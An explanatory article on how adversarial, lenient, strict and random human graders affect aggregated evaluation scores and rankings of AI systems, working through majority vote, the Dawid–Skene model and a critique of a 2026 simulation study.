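# Robustness of aggregated human evaluations of AI systems to adversarial, lenient and strict graders

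## Consensus scores, the kinds of bad grader, and how the damage is measured

In human evaluation of an AI system, people judge its outputs, for example by rating a chatbot's answers from 1 to 5, marking a summary as accurate or inaccurate, or choosing the better of two images. Developers use the results to compare models, to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and as training data. Because people disagree and make mistakes, evaluators usually collect several judgments of each output and merge them into one score. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual number of judgments at three to five. Merging works well when the mistakes are small and unrelated to one another, but less well when some graders are careless, biased or trying to sabotage the result. Robustness researchers study how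 wrong the merged score becomes as the number of such graders grows.

### From ratings to a consensus score

Suppose three AI systems, A, B and C, answer the same prompt, and three people rate each answer from 1 (useless) to 5 (excellent).

| | A's answer | B's answer | C's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Grader 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Grader 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean | 4.33 | 2.67 | 2.00 |
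| Median | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Each answer is an item, and each person who rates it is a grader. An aggregation rule, such as the mean or the median, combines the graders' ratings of an item into one consensus score. With many prompts, a system's score is the average of its items' consensus scores. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) builds its evaluation framework on this structure. It computes a credit for each item from its graders' labels, then averages the credits of each system's items. It lets each grader see only some of the items, as most real projects do.

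When graders assign labels such as "safe" and "unsafe", the most common way to combine the labels is majority vote, which gives each item the label that most of its graders chose. The Dawid–Skene model, a statistical alternative from 1979, uses only the ratings to estimate each grader's error rates and the true labels together.

Judging whether a consensus score is wrong requires a true score to compare it with. In a simulation, the experimenter sets the true score. With real data, researchers need a substitute, such as ratings by experts or by a much larger panel. The definitions below count any systematic departure from this reference standard as error, even though a strict grader may just hold a different view of what counts as safe.

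### The kinds of bad grader

A lenient grader rates systematically higher than the reference standard, and a strict grader systematically lower. The size of the shift is the grader's severity, positive for strict graders and negative for lenient ones, so a grader with a severity of +1 gives a 3 where the reference is 4. A random grader, often called a spammer, gives ratings that carry no information about the item. An adversarial grader picks ratings in order to make the result wrong. Colluding graders are bad graders who coordinate their answers, so that their errors coincide. If the true scores of the three answers above are 4, 3 and 2, these people might rate them as follows:

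| | A's answer | B's answer | C's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Lenient by one point | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Strict by one point | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Random (one possible draw) | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Adversarial, wants C to win | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Two colluders, want B to win | 1 and 1 | 5 and 5 | 1 and 1 |

The adversary in this table is crude and easy to catch. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, illustrate a subtler kind with six items whose true ratings run from 1 down to 0.1. Their two adversaries give the three best items their true ratings but give the worst item a perfect 1, so checking them on the best items would not expose them. A reliable grader in the same example rates the worst item 0.4 instead of 0.1 but still ranks all six correctly, which shows that a grader can be lenient without being unreliable.

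Real spammers do not neatly fit the definition of a random grader either. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) compared known spammers with other graders and found most of them statistically indistinguishable from honest people. Those who did stand out tended to repeat the same answer. A person who clicks 3 on everything conveys no information, but two such people agree perfectly, so they look like colluders even though they acted independently.

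What these graders do to an average depends on the direction of their errors. Take a large pool of accurate graders, replace a fifth of them, and look at the average scores of A and C, whose true values are 4 and 2. If the newcomers are lenient by one point, A rises to 4.2 and C to 2.2. All their errors point the same way, so collecting more ratings from the same mix of people does nothing to shrink the shift. (Strict graders would offset it, if there happened to be equally many of them with equal severity.)

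If the new graders rate at random and use all five points equally often, their ratings average 3, and the scores become 3.8 and 2.2. Averaging over many items removes most of the random scatter. With one random grader among five on each item, the scatter is about 0.28 points per item but only 0.03 in the average of 100 items. Averaging does not remove the pull towards the middle of the scale, which for system A is as large as the shift from the lenient graders. The ranking stays the same, but the gap between the systems is smaller.

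Adversaries who give A a 1 and C a 5 do far more damage with the same number of graders. When they make up a fifth of the pool, the average scores are 3.4 for A and 2.6 for C. At two fifths, the averages are 2.8 and 3.2, which puts the worse system ahead. If ε is the contamination share, the fraction of graders who are bad, and g is the true gap between the two systems, then the gap between their average scores is (1 − ε)g − 4ε. This reaches zero at ε = g/(g + 4), which is one third for A and C. Leaderboards often compare nearly equal systems, and adversaries can erase a gap of 0.2 points with less than 5% of the pool.

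### A few graders can supply most of the ratings

These calculations assume that everyone contributes equally, but in practice people rarely do. In Community Notes, users of the social network X rate the helpfulness of notes attached to posts. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that the most active 1% of raters supply 23.1% of the ratings and the top 10% supply 61.5%. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with 20% of users supplying about 80% of the ratings.

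For years, a small group of workers has supplied much of the data collected for AI systems. *WebGPT* (2021) reports that five of 56 contractors provided around half of the data for a language model that answers questions with the help of a web browser. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an early stage at which roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the comparisons and dialogues.

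So "10% bad graders" can mean almost any share of bad ratings, and it matters whether a study varies the share of graders or the share of ratings. Spammers who work for money have a reason to be prolific, since they earn more the faster they click. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) paid eight people to label the political stance of each Reddit post. Agreement in two batches fell to 0.746 and 0.710, when tests had led the team to expect about 0.80. The team traced the drop to several prolific workers who were labelling without reading. All of these workers had passed the platform's screens, which required an approval rating of at least 98% and a record of at least 1,000 tasks. The team removed everyone who agreed with the majority of their fellow graders less than a quarter of the time and had the posts labelled again, after which agreement rose to 0.866 and 0.908. Removing people for disagreeing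 accounts for some of that gain, but its size suggests that a few workers had done a great deal of damage.

Some leaderboards have votes spread across many users. *3D Arena* (2025) reports 123,243 votes from 8,096 users, with a median of 8 votes per user, on a public leaderboard for AI systems that generate three-dimensional objects. Only 3.7% of users cast more than 50 votes, but they must account for at least 12% of the total.

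### What 20% adversaries do to a single item

A second reason the share of bad graders in the pool is a poor guide is that each item gets only a few graders, and by chance some items get mostly bad ones. Majority vote can fail on those items even when honest graders outnumber adversaries in the pool. With a large enough panel for each item, that honest majority is enough to make majority vote safe.

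Suppose that a project draws each item's graders at random from a large pool with contamination share ε. With three graders, the adversaries have a majority if exactly two of the three are adversarial or if all three are. There are three ways to choose the two, each with probability ε²(1 − ε), and the chance of all three is ε³. The total is

P = 3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³

For ε = 0.2 this comes to 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104, or 10.4% of items. With five graders the adversaries need three, four or five seats:

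P = 10ε³(1 − ε)² + 5ε⁴(1 − ε) + ε⁵

which for ε = 0.2 gives 0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.0003, about 5.8%. Both are cases of the binomial formula, in which the probability of exactly j adversaries among k graders is the number of ways to choose j people from k, times εʲ(1 − ε)ᵏ⁻ʲ.

| Adversaries in the pool | Majority on an item, 3 graders | Majority on an item, 5 graders | At least one on an item, 3 graders | At least one on an item, 5 graders |
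|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 27.1% | 41.0% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 48.8% | 67.2% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 78.4% | 92.2% |

Raising the share of adversarial graders from 10% to 20% nearly quadruples the number of items they control when each item has three graders, and multiplies it by almost seven when each has five. At 40%, using five graders instead of three hardly helps. The "at least one" columns matter for rules like the plain average, because one extreme rating can move the score. When 20% of graders are adversarial, about half of all three-grader items have at least one adversary.

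These numbers are still optimistic, because they leave out honest graders' mistakes. Suppose the task has two labels and honest graders pick the wrong one 10% of the time. Without adversaries, a three-person majority is wrong on 2.8% of items. With 20% adversaries who always choose the wrong label, any single rating is wrong with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, and the majority is wrong on 19.1% of items. With five graders it is wrong on 13.8%. Many of these errors occur on items where adversaries are a minority of the graders, because honest mistakes add to the wrong votes.

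The formula also assumes that graders are assigned at random from a large pool. In a pool of ten graders with two adversaries, both are assigned to the same three-grader item only 6.7% of the time, and they can never outvote the others on a five-grader item. If graders choose their own items, two colluders can pick the same one.

### Score error, ranking error and breakdown

Evaluators use consensus scores to judge whether a system reaches a given level, such as 4 out of 5, and to rank systems. Score error measures how far the consensus scores are from the true scores. It is usually reported as the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between the two, or its square root (RMSE), which is in the same units as the ratings. Ranking error measures how far the consensus order is from the true order, often with Kendall's tau. When there are no ties, tau is the number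 of pairs of systems that the consensus scores put in the right order, minus the number they put in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and −1 for a fully reversed one.

A set of consensus scores can have a lower RMSE than another and still have a worse tau. Suppose three systems have true scores of 4.0, 3.4 and 3.1, and every grader is lenient by half a point. The consensus scores are then 4.5, 3.9 and 3.6. The RMSE is 0.5, and a developer who requires a score of 4.2 for release would release the first system, whose true score is only 4.0. Tau is still exactly 1, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking. If the consensus scores were 4.0, 3.2 and 3.3, the RMSE would be only about 0.16, but the second and third systems would change places and tau would drop to 0.33. Similarly, when Bonagiri and colleagues simulated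 up to 40% adversarial graders, majority vote's score error rose sharply, but every rule they tested kept its ranking accuracy above 98.8%.

A shift is harmless to the ranking only if it is the same for all systems. If graders who are strict by half a point rate a system worth 4.0, and graders who are lenient by half a point rate a system worth 3.4, the scores are 3.5 and 3.9, in the wrong order. The ends of the scale can also hide differences between answers. On a scale that stops at 5, a grader who is lenient by two points would rate answers worth 4, 3 and 2 as 5, 5 and 4, losing the difference between the best two.

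Both kinds of error describe the damage at one contamination share, while the breakdown point describes how a rule behaves as the share grows. It is the smallest share at which bad graders can push the result arbitrarily far or, on a bounded scale such as 1 to 5, to the end of the scale. For a majority vote over a large panel, it is one half. The breakdown point marks only total failure, so a rule with a high one can still be distorted by a smaller share of bad graders. For example, a plain average on a 1–5 scale reaches 1 only if every grader gives a 1, but the first bad grader already moves it.

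A consensus score degrades gracefully if its error rises slowly, without a sudden jump, as the share of bad graders grows. Large panels do not guarantee this. With 101 graders on each item, adversaries hold a majority on about 2% of items when they make up 40% of the pool, on half the items at 50%, and on about 98% at 60%. A panel this large protects very well until adversaries approach half the pool, then fails abruptly. With three graders the figures are 35%, 50% and 65%, so the damage grows more gradually but starts at a much lower share of adversaries. The better panel size depends on how many bad graders one expects.

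### How many graders are bad in practice

The measured share of bad graders varies with where the graders come from. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and found only two that had several graders per question and still included the answers of known spammers. In one, a set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations called DICES-350, 19 of 123 graders (15%) were spammers. In the other, a survey of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, 40 of 207 (19%) were. Smaller projects report similar shares. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) recruited 20 people through Prolific, a rival platform, to judge whether the user in a conversation was a human or a bot. It dropped four for leaving work unfinished or failing to recognise an obviously artificial conversation.

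Much recent work tries to count graders who are not people, and the estimates conflict. Most of it concerns survey respondents, who come from the same platforms as many graders. Andrew Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and detected automated answering in 11–16% of cases on Mechanical Turk and in at most 1% on every other platform. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found that between 6% and 41% of participants failed their tests for AI, depending on the platform. Some of those were surely human, since 2.4% of people tested in person also failed, but that rate is too low to explain the difference between the two studies. Gordon works for Prolific, which paid for his study and built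 the detector he used. Outsiders cannot check that detector, as the political scientist Sean Westwood points out in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). Both teams agree that the problem is far worse on some platforms than on others.

Human carelessness is probably a larger problem than automation on most platforms. Gordon and his colleagues found that differences in the quality of human answers had several times the effect of automation. Justin Sulik, who studies online data collection, estimates in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* that 5–10% of online data is likely to be junk, depending on the platform. A project that screens its graders can therefore reasonably assume a contamination share of 5–20%, and 40% is conceivable for one that recruits on the wrong platform and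 doesn't screen. None of these studies counted saboteurs, however, so a simulation with 40% adversarial graders is a stress test, and it is much harsher than one with 40% careless graders.

People who answer with the help of a chatbot are harder to classify. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same short survey on two platforms in the summer of 2025, with about 50 participants on each, and looked for pasted text and admissions of AI use. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. Across the study, 67.4% of the suspected AI users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others, although current chatbots answer it easily. Xu and Malkin suspect that some of these people had a chatbot write their text and clicked through the rest themselves without paying attention. If so, an AI-written comment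 beside a rating may be a sign that the grader rated at random.

When the chatbot shapes graders' judgments, their errors are no longer independent. The written answers that Xu and Malkin attributed to AI resembled one another more closely than the human answers did, and 40.8% of the Mechanical Turk participants in the comparison had closely related internet addresses, a possible sign of coordination. The binomial figures above assume that each item's graders are independent draws from the pool. Three graders who consult the same chatbot are closer to one draw, because if the chatbot is wrong about an item, all three are likely to be wrong.

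## A simulation with up to 40% adversarial, strict or lenient graders

Bonagiri and colleagues simulated six AI systems, gave each a true quality between 0 and 1, and had simulated graders label the systems' answers. They raised the share of adversarial, strict or lenient graders from 0% to 40% in steps of ten percentage points and measured how far the systems' scores moved from their true values. They compared majority vote, the Dawid–Skene model and posterior expected credit, which is the scoring rule of their STABLEVAL framework. Expected credit uses the same statistical model as Dawid–Skene but keeps the probabilities instead of turning them into labels.

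### The Dawid–Skene model step by step

Majority vote gives every grader the same weight, including those who are usually wrong. Weighting graders by their reliability instead requires an estimate of how often each one is wrong. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gives a way to estimate this without the true labels. The method was developed for patient records, which contain errors but have no correct version to check them against. It estimates the true labels from the graders' reliability, then the reliability from the labels, and repeats.

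The model describes each grader by a confusion matrix, which lists how probable each answer is for each true label. A strict grader's matrix might look like this:

| True label | Answers "incorrect" | Answers "partly correct" | Answers "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Partly correct | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Correct | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

Each row adds up to 1. A perfect grader's matrix has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. A random grader's rows are all the same, because their answers do not depend on the truth. The model also includes a class prior, which gives the shares of items that are incorrect, partly correct and correct.

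Nobody knows these numbers in advance, so the algorithm needs initial estimates. Bonagiri and colleagues calculate the initial class prior from the majority-vote labels and give every grader the same, nearly perfect confusion matrix. The algorithm then alternates between an expectation step (E-step) and a maximisation step (M-step).

The E-step works out how probable each label is for each item. For a label c, it multiplies the class prior μ(c) by the probability that each grader would answer as they did if c were the truth:

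P(c) ∝ μ(c) × π₁(c, y₁) × π₂(c, y₂) × …

Here y₁ is the first grader's answer and π₁(c, y₁) is the matching entry in that grader's confusion matrix. Dividing by the sum over all labels makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The M-step uses these probabilities to re-estimate each grader's error rates. Suppose a grader labelled three items "correct", "incorrect" and "correct", and the E-step put the probabilities that the items are correct at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. In expectation, the grader saw 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 2.0 correct items and recognised 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 of them, so their estimated chance of recognising a correct item is 1.2/2.0 = 0.6. The new class prior is the average of the label probabilities over all items. Adding a small constant to each count keeps a grader's estimated error rates from being exactly 0 after only a few labels.

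The two steps repeat until the model's fit to the ratings stops improving. Because all graders start out equal, the first E-step mostly reproduces the majority vote. Graders who often disagree with that vote then lose influence, which changes some of the labels. The new labels then change the estimates of the graders.

### Two good graders can outvote three poor ones

Suppose five people judge whether an answer is correct. Two of them, who are right 90% of the time, say "correct". The other three, who are right only 55% of the time, say "incorrect", so the majority vote is "incorrect".

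The E-step compares how well each label explains the five answers. If the answer really is correct, a good grader says so with probability 0.9, against 0.1 if it is incorrect, so each good grader multiplies the odds for "correct" by 9. Each poor grader multiplies them by 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. If correct and incorrect answers are equally common overall, the odds are

(0.9/0.1)² × (0.45/0.55)³ = 81 × 0.548 ≈ 44

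to 1 for "correct", a probability of 97.8%. On the logarithmic scale, where evidence adds up instead of multiplying, one of these good graders counts for about eleven of the poor ones.

By the same arithmetic, a grader who is usually wrong can also be useful. An adversary who is wrong 90% of the time, independently of the other graders, says "incorrect" with probability 0.9 if the answer is correct and 0.1 if it isn't. If this adversary replaces one of the good graders and says "incorrect", the odds that the answer is correct again rise ninefold, exactly as if an honest grader had said "correct". *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2016) measures the contribution of a grader with accuracy p on a two-label task by (2p − 1)². This is 0.64 for accuracies of both 0.9 and 0.1, but only 0.01 for 0.55, and 0 for a grader who guesses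 at random.

The equivalence is weaker with three labels, because an adversary's labels are fully useful only if their errors follow a predictable pattern. If an adversary who is wrong 90% of the time picks at random between the two wrong labels, their "incorrect" is evidence that the item is either partly correct or correct, but not of which one.

The algorithm must also identify the adversarial graders. On a two-label task where both labels are equally common, swapping all the true labels and replacing every grader's accuracy p with 1 − p does not change the probability of the ratings. The ratings alone therefore cannot show whether most graders are honest or most are adversarial. Gao and Zhou resolve this by assuming that graders are right more than half the time on average. Bonagiri and colleagues make much the same assumption by starting from the majority vote.

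### Keeping the probabilities instead of picking a label

Having computed the probabilities, the Dawid–Skene rule in this comparison gives each item its most probable label. Expected credit averages over the labels instead. If the model puts the chances of "incorrect", "partly correct" and "correct" at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and these labels are worth 0, 0.5 and 1 point, the item earns

0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.75

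instead of the full point that its most probable label would bring.

With expected credit, the score of an item that splits the graders no longer flips between 0 and 1 when one grader changes their mind. But in the simulation, expected credit had a higher score error than Dawid–Skene in every setting that Bonagiri and colleagues tested. They attribute this to the methods' different aims, since Dawid–Skene is designed to recover labels and expected credit is designed to produce stable rankings.

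The shared class prior offers a more specific explanation. The model uses one prior for all systems, so when evidence on an item is weak, its credit moves towards the average of all systems. Suppose a system is right on 85% of items, half of all items in the evaluation are correct, and the graders' combined verdict on each item is right 95% of the time. Picking the more probable label gives the system a score of 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.815. With expected credit, each "correct" verdict is worth 0.95 and each "incorrect" verdict 0.05, so the score is 0.815 × 0.95 + 0.185 × 0.05 ≈ 0.784. Both scores are too low, but expected credit is nearly twice as far off. A separate class prior for each system would in principle remove this bias.

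The same compression appears in real data. On MT-Bench, a set of human judgments of six chatbots, the gap between the best and worst system is 0.743 under Dawid–Skene and 0.716 under expected credit.

### How the error grows

The mean squared errors below are in thousandths, so 2.02 means 0.00202.

| Type of bad grader | Rule | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Majority vote | 2.02 | 3.14 | 4.29 | 6.31 | 8.42 |
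| | Dawid–Skene | 1.38 | 1.69 | 2.04 | 2.57 | 3.47 |
| | Expected credit | 2.05 | 2.58 | 3.21 | 4.11 | 5.54 |
| Strict | Majority vote | 1.93 | 1.85 | 2.02 | 2.53 | 3.65 |
| | Dawid–Skene | 1.31 | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.51 | 1.69 |
| | Expected credit | 1.79 | 1.90 | 2.05 | 2.29 | 2.60 |
| Lenient | Majority vote | 1.77 | 1.89 | 2.33 | 3.14 | 4.44 |
| | Dawid–Skene | 1.23 | 1.33 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.87 |
| | Expected credit | 1.77 | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.86 |

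Adversarial graders increase error the most under every aggregation rule. Raising their share from zero to 40% roughly quadruples majority vote's squared error and multiplies Dawid–Skene's by 2.5. Dawid–Skene with 20% adversaries is about as accurate as majority vote with none. Strict and lenient graders barely affect Dawid–Skene's accuracy, because its confusion matrices can describe a consistent bias.

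Squared errors exaggerate the steepness of these curves. On a scale from 0 to 100, majority vote's typical error (RMSE) rises from 4.5 points with no adversaries to 9.2 points when 40% of graders are adversarial, or about one point for every additional 10% of adversaries. Dawid–Skene's rises from 3.7 to 5.9 points. The errors of all three rules grow gradually up to 40%, though they start at different levels and grow at different rates.

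Bonagiri and colleagues write that expected credit consistently improves on majority vote, but their figures contradict this. Expected credit has a higher error than majority vote in six of the settings they report: three labels per item, systems close in quality, no adversaries, 10% strict graders, 20% strict graders, and 10% lenient graders. The difference is tiny in four of the six, but with three labels per item the error is 5.71 against majority vote's 4.78. Three labels are common in practice, and they leave more items uncertain, which is where the pull towards the average does most harm. With nine labels per item, expected credit has the lower error, at 0.96 against 1.09.

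### Why the first strict graders do so little harm

Majority vote's error barely changes as the share of strict graders rises from 0% to 20%, with a dip at 10%. This is partly because one strict grader in a panel of five can change a two-label verdict only when the other four split evenly.

Strict graders may also have cancelled out lenient ones already in the pool. The paper does not give the error rates of its simulated graders, but its results hint at the mix. The errors and rankings with 0% adversaries are identical to those with 20% strict graders under all three rules, so the experiment that varied adversaries almost certainly included 20% strict graders. The errors with 0% adversaries also fall between those with 10% and 20% lenient graders, which suggests that between 10% and 20% of the pool was lenient. If so, about a third of the "0% adversaries" pool was already either strict or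 lenient.

Lenient and strict biases can offset each other. In one example, a system is right on half its items, and graders normally mislabel 10% of items. If 15% of the pool is lenient and calls 40% of incorrect answers correct, a five-person majority is wrong on 2.4% of incorrect answers but only 0.9% of correct ones, so the system scores 0.8 points too high out of 100. If another 15% of the pool is strict to the same degree, the majority is wrong on 2.4% of both kinds of answer. It mislabels more answers overall, but the errors cancel and the score is exactly right.

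However, the balance depends on how accurate the system is. When a system answers 85% of items correctly, graders make far more mistakes on correct answers than on incorrect ones, and adding the strict graders moves its score from 0.4 points too low to 1.7 points too low. Offsetting may therefore help middling systems but hurt good ones in the same evaluation.

The simulation gives only weak evidence that offsetting occurred. The first lenient graders raised majority vote's error from 1.77 to 1.89. If offsetting were strong, they should have reduced the error too, since there were probably plenty of strict graders to balance. The dip in the strict curve is only 0.08, and the paper's captions and tables differ by up to 0.11 for the same settings, so the dip could easily be due to chance.

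### Rankings survive, at least when systems are far apart

Even with 40% adversarial graders, majority vote put 98.8% of system pairs in the right order, Dawid–Skene 99.7% and expected credit 99.8%. The six systems form 15 pairs, so majority vote put one pair in the wrong order every five or six simulated evaluations, on average.

The rankings change little because most of the error moves scores towards the middle, as the error from random graders does. Two systems switch places only when the remaining gap between their scores is small enough for chance to reverse it.

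In the standard setting the gaps were large. The true qualities were 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.20, and only the top two systems were close. Bonagiri and colleagues also tried six systems spaced evenly from 0.75 down to 0.50. (A caption in the paper assigns the two lists the other way round, but the ranking results make sense only in this order.)

| Setting | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Expected credit |
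|---|---|---|---|
| Systems far apart: pairs in the right order | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Systems close together: pairs in the right order | 96.9% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| Systems far apart: MSE, thousandths | 2.62 | 1.56 | 2.36 |
| Systems close together: MSE, thousandths | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.72 |

With the closely matched systems, majority vote swapped a pair in nearly half of the evaluations, although its score error was less than a quarter as large. Scores near the middle of the scale can't be compressed much, but small errors are enough to reorder the systems. This is the case that matters for most leaderboards, and the study reports no run that combines close systems with a large share of adversaries. The 98.8% figure therefore doesn't show how safe the top places on a leaderboard are.

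### How hostile were the adversaries?

The simulated adversaries must have been fairly mild. If adversaries always gave the opposite label on a two-label task and everyone else was right 90% of the time, a five-person majority would be wrong on 42.5% of items with 40% adversaries. The mean squared error for the six widely spaced systems would then be about 44 thousandths, five times the 8.42 thousandths in the study. Either the simulated adversaries were often right, or they spread their answers over several wrong labels and so rarely outvoted the honest graders.

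Dawid–Skene's curve is consistent with this. If the adversaries had lied independently and predictably 90% of the time, the rule should have lost almost no accuracy with enough data, because it could have inverted their answers. Its error instead rose 2.5-fold, which suggests that the adversaries' answers carried little information, like those of a careless or confused person.

The study also stops at 40%, so it can't show how Dawid–Skene's advantage over majority vote can abruptly become an equally large disadvantage once adversaries outnumber honest graders. An example is a two-label task with five graders per item, where honest graders are right 90% of the time, adversaries are wrong 90% of the time, and there are enough items for the model to learn everyone's error rates. At 40% adversaries, majority vote is wrong on 35% of items, while Dawid–Skene inverts the adversaries' answers and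 is wrong on only 0.9%. At 60%, majority vote is wrong on 65% of items. Dawid–Skene, starting from that majority, would most likely treat the adversaries as reliable, invert the honest graders' answers, and be wrong on 99.1%.

The comparison may also favor Dawid–Skene and expected credit because both assume that a grader makes the same kinds of mistakes on every item and that, once the true label is fixed, graders err independently. A simulation that gives each grader a fixed type and draws their answers separately satisfies both assumptions. Real graders can share a misunderstanding of the instructions, consult the same chatbot or collude. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that shared biases could break the independence assumption. Gao and Zhou construct a case in which most graders are random and Dawid–Skene still recovers the true labels while majority vote does not, but they also show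 that majority vote is more robust when the model's assumptions are wrong.

The hard items, which make up 20% of items in the standard setting, probably strain Dawid–Skene's assumptions. Without them, its error falls from 1.56 to 0.36, and majority vote's falls from 2.62 to 1.10. In relative terms, the hard items increase Dawid–Skene's error more than 40% adversarial graders do. A hard item can mislead many graders at once, and Dawid–Skene treats their agreement as independent evidence because it doesn't model item difficulty.

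### Does the ranking change when the graders change?

Bonagiri and colleagues consider score error less important than ranking stability. They define stability as the average Kendall's tau between the ranking produced by all the graders and the rankings produced by many random subsets of a fixed size. It equals 1 if the ranking never changes. Stability measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a method that always ranked systems alphabetically would also score 1.

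In the simulation, majority vote's stability was between 0.985 and 0.988, depending on the number of labels per item. Dawid–Skene, which models the graders, did slightly better, at 0.989 to 0.992. Expected credit also models the graders but keeps the probabilities instead of picking labels, and its stability matched Dawid–Skene's to three decimals in every setting.

Two propositions support the theoretical case for expected credit. According to the first, majority vote has a stability below 1 whenever at least one item was decided by a single vote, because removing a deciding grader can flip that item. But flipping one item doesn't necessarily change a ranking. If one system is right on 90 of 100 items and another on 10, flipping one item can't reverse their order. The proof sketch includes the condition that the gaps between scores be small enough, but the proposition omits it.

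One of the study's own datasets, QAGS, illustrates the omission. Crowdworkers gave each sentence in a set of machine-written summaries three yes-or-no labels for whether the source article supported it. They disagreed on 34.4% of the 953 sentences, so a single vote decided more than 300 of them. Majority vote still ranked the two systems the same way in every subset, because their scores, 0.744 and 0.485, were far apart.

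The other proposition holds that expected credit becomes perfectly stable as the number of items grows without limit, provided that the model is correct, its parameters can be recovered from the ratings, and no two systems tie. Under these conditions, the scores from the full pool and from a subset should converge, but the shared class prior prevents this. For the system that is right on 85% of items, expected credit was 0.784 when the graders' joint verdict was right 95% of the time. If a smaller panel is right only 90% of the time, the score is 0.724, and adding items does not close the gap. The scores do converge if all systems draw their items from the same class prior, but then all systems are equally good, which violates the no-ties condition.

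The order of the systems can still become stable, since a better system keeps a higher expected score with either panel. The same is true of majority vote, as long as the majority is more likely to approve a correct answer than an incorrect one. With unlimited items, both rules would settle on a fixed ranking, so the proposition gives no reason to prefer expected credit. Real evaluations also have far fewer items than the theory requires. Gao and Zhou's guarantee for a simpler version of the model, in which every grader labels every item, requires at least n² log m items, where n is the number of graders and m the number of items. For the 65 graders of MT-Bench, this would be about 45,000 items. The dataset has 960, with about seven labels each. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, but it gives a sense of how much smaller ordinary datasets are than those the theory covers.

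### Results with real graders

MT-Bench provides the best evidence for expected credit. Its graders were unanimous on only 16.6% of responses, and two graders of the same response agreed 53% of the time. When Bonagiri and colleagues resampled the graders, the standard deviation of a system's rank was 0.259 places under majority vote, 0.223 under Dawid–Skene and 0.197 under expected credit. With all graders included, the three rules ranked the six chatbots identically but gave different scores. Vicuna, for example, scored 0.478 under majority vote and 0.622 under expected credit.

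The result is harder to interpret because the labels came from comparisons. MT-Bench graders compared two responses and chose a winner or declared a tie, and Bonagiri and colleagues recorded a win as "correct", a tie as "partly correct" and a loss as "incorrect". A mediocre response therefore counts as correct against a weak opponent and incorrect against a strong one. Two careful graders who saw it next to different opponents would seem to disagree, and the model would treat this as unreliability or an ambiguous response. When they tested other ways of converting the votes, the ranking changed only if ties counted as wins, which swapped the top two chatbots, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. But every version still labels single responses based on comparisons, so none removes the opponent's influence.

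The result reversed on MSLR, a set of summaries of medical evidence. It has only two graders, six systems and 39 summaries, with four to eight summaries per system. Ranks varied by 0.503 places under both majority vote and Dawid–Skene, and by 0.587 under expected credit. Five of the six systems changed rank when expected credit replaced majority vote. Without a third grader, the model had little evidence of who was wrong on the 12 summaries where the two disagreed. It still estimated their accuracies, at 0.794 and 0.652, and used those estimates to weight their answers.

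In a fourth dataset, ConvAbuse, eight graders rated how abusive conversations with two chatbots were. The graders agreed on most conversations, and every rule gave the same ranking in every subset. In their summary for general readers, Bonagiri and colleagues write that majority vote "often flipped" across these tests while their own rankings stayed consistent. That is true of MT-Bench at most, because majority vote never changed its ranking on QAGS or ConvAbuse, and on MSLR its ranking was more stable than theirs.

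## Crowd labels when bad graders collude or label few items

In Bonagiri and colleagues' simulation, the Dawid–Skene model kept most of its accuracy even when 40% of the graders were adversarial. Its advantage over majority vote depends on each grader labelling enough items for the model to estimate their error rates, and on graders making their mistakes independently. Both conditions often fail in crowd labelling, where many strangers label items for small payments.

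Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, simulated a case where both hold. Twelve graders give yes-or-no labels to 1,500 items. Five are experts, who are right on 85–97% of items, five are mediocre (58–72%), and two are adversarial (35–50%). A second pool, used for comparison, replaces the adversaries with two more mediocre graders.

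| Labels per item | Majority vote, two adversaries | Dawid–Skene, two adversaries | Majority vote, no adversaries | Dawid–Skene, no adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81.2% | 88.2% | 85.4% | 88.7% |
| 5 | 87.3% | 94.4% | 91.1% | 94.6% |
| 7 | 91.0% | 97.0% | 94.2% | 97.2% |

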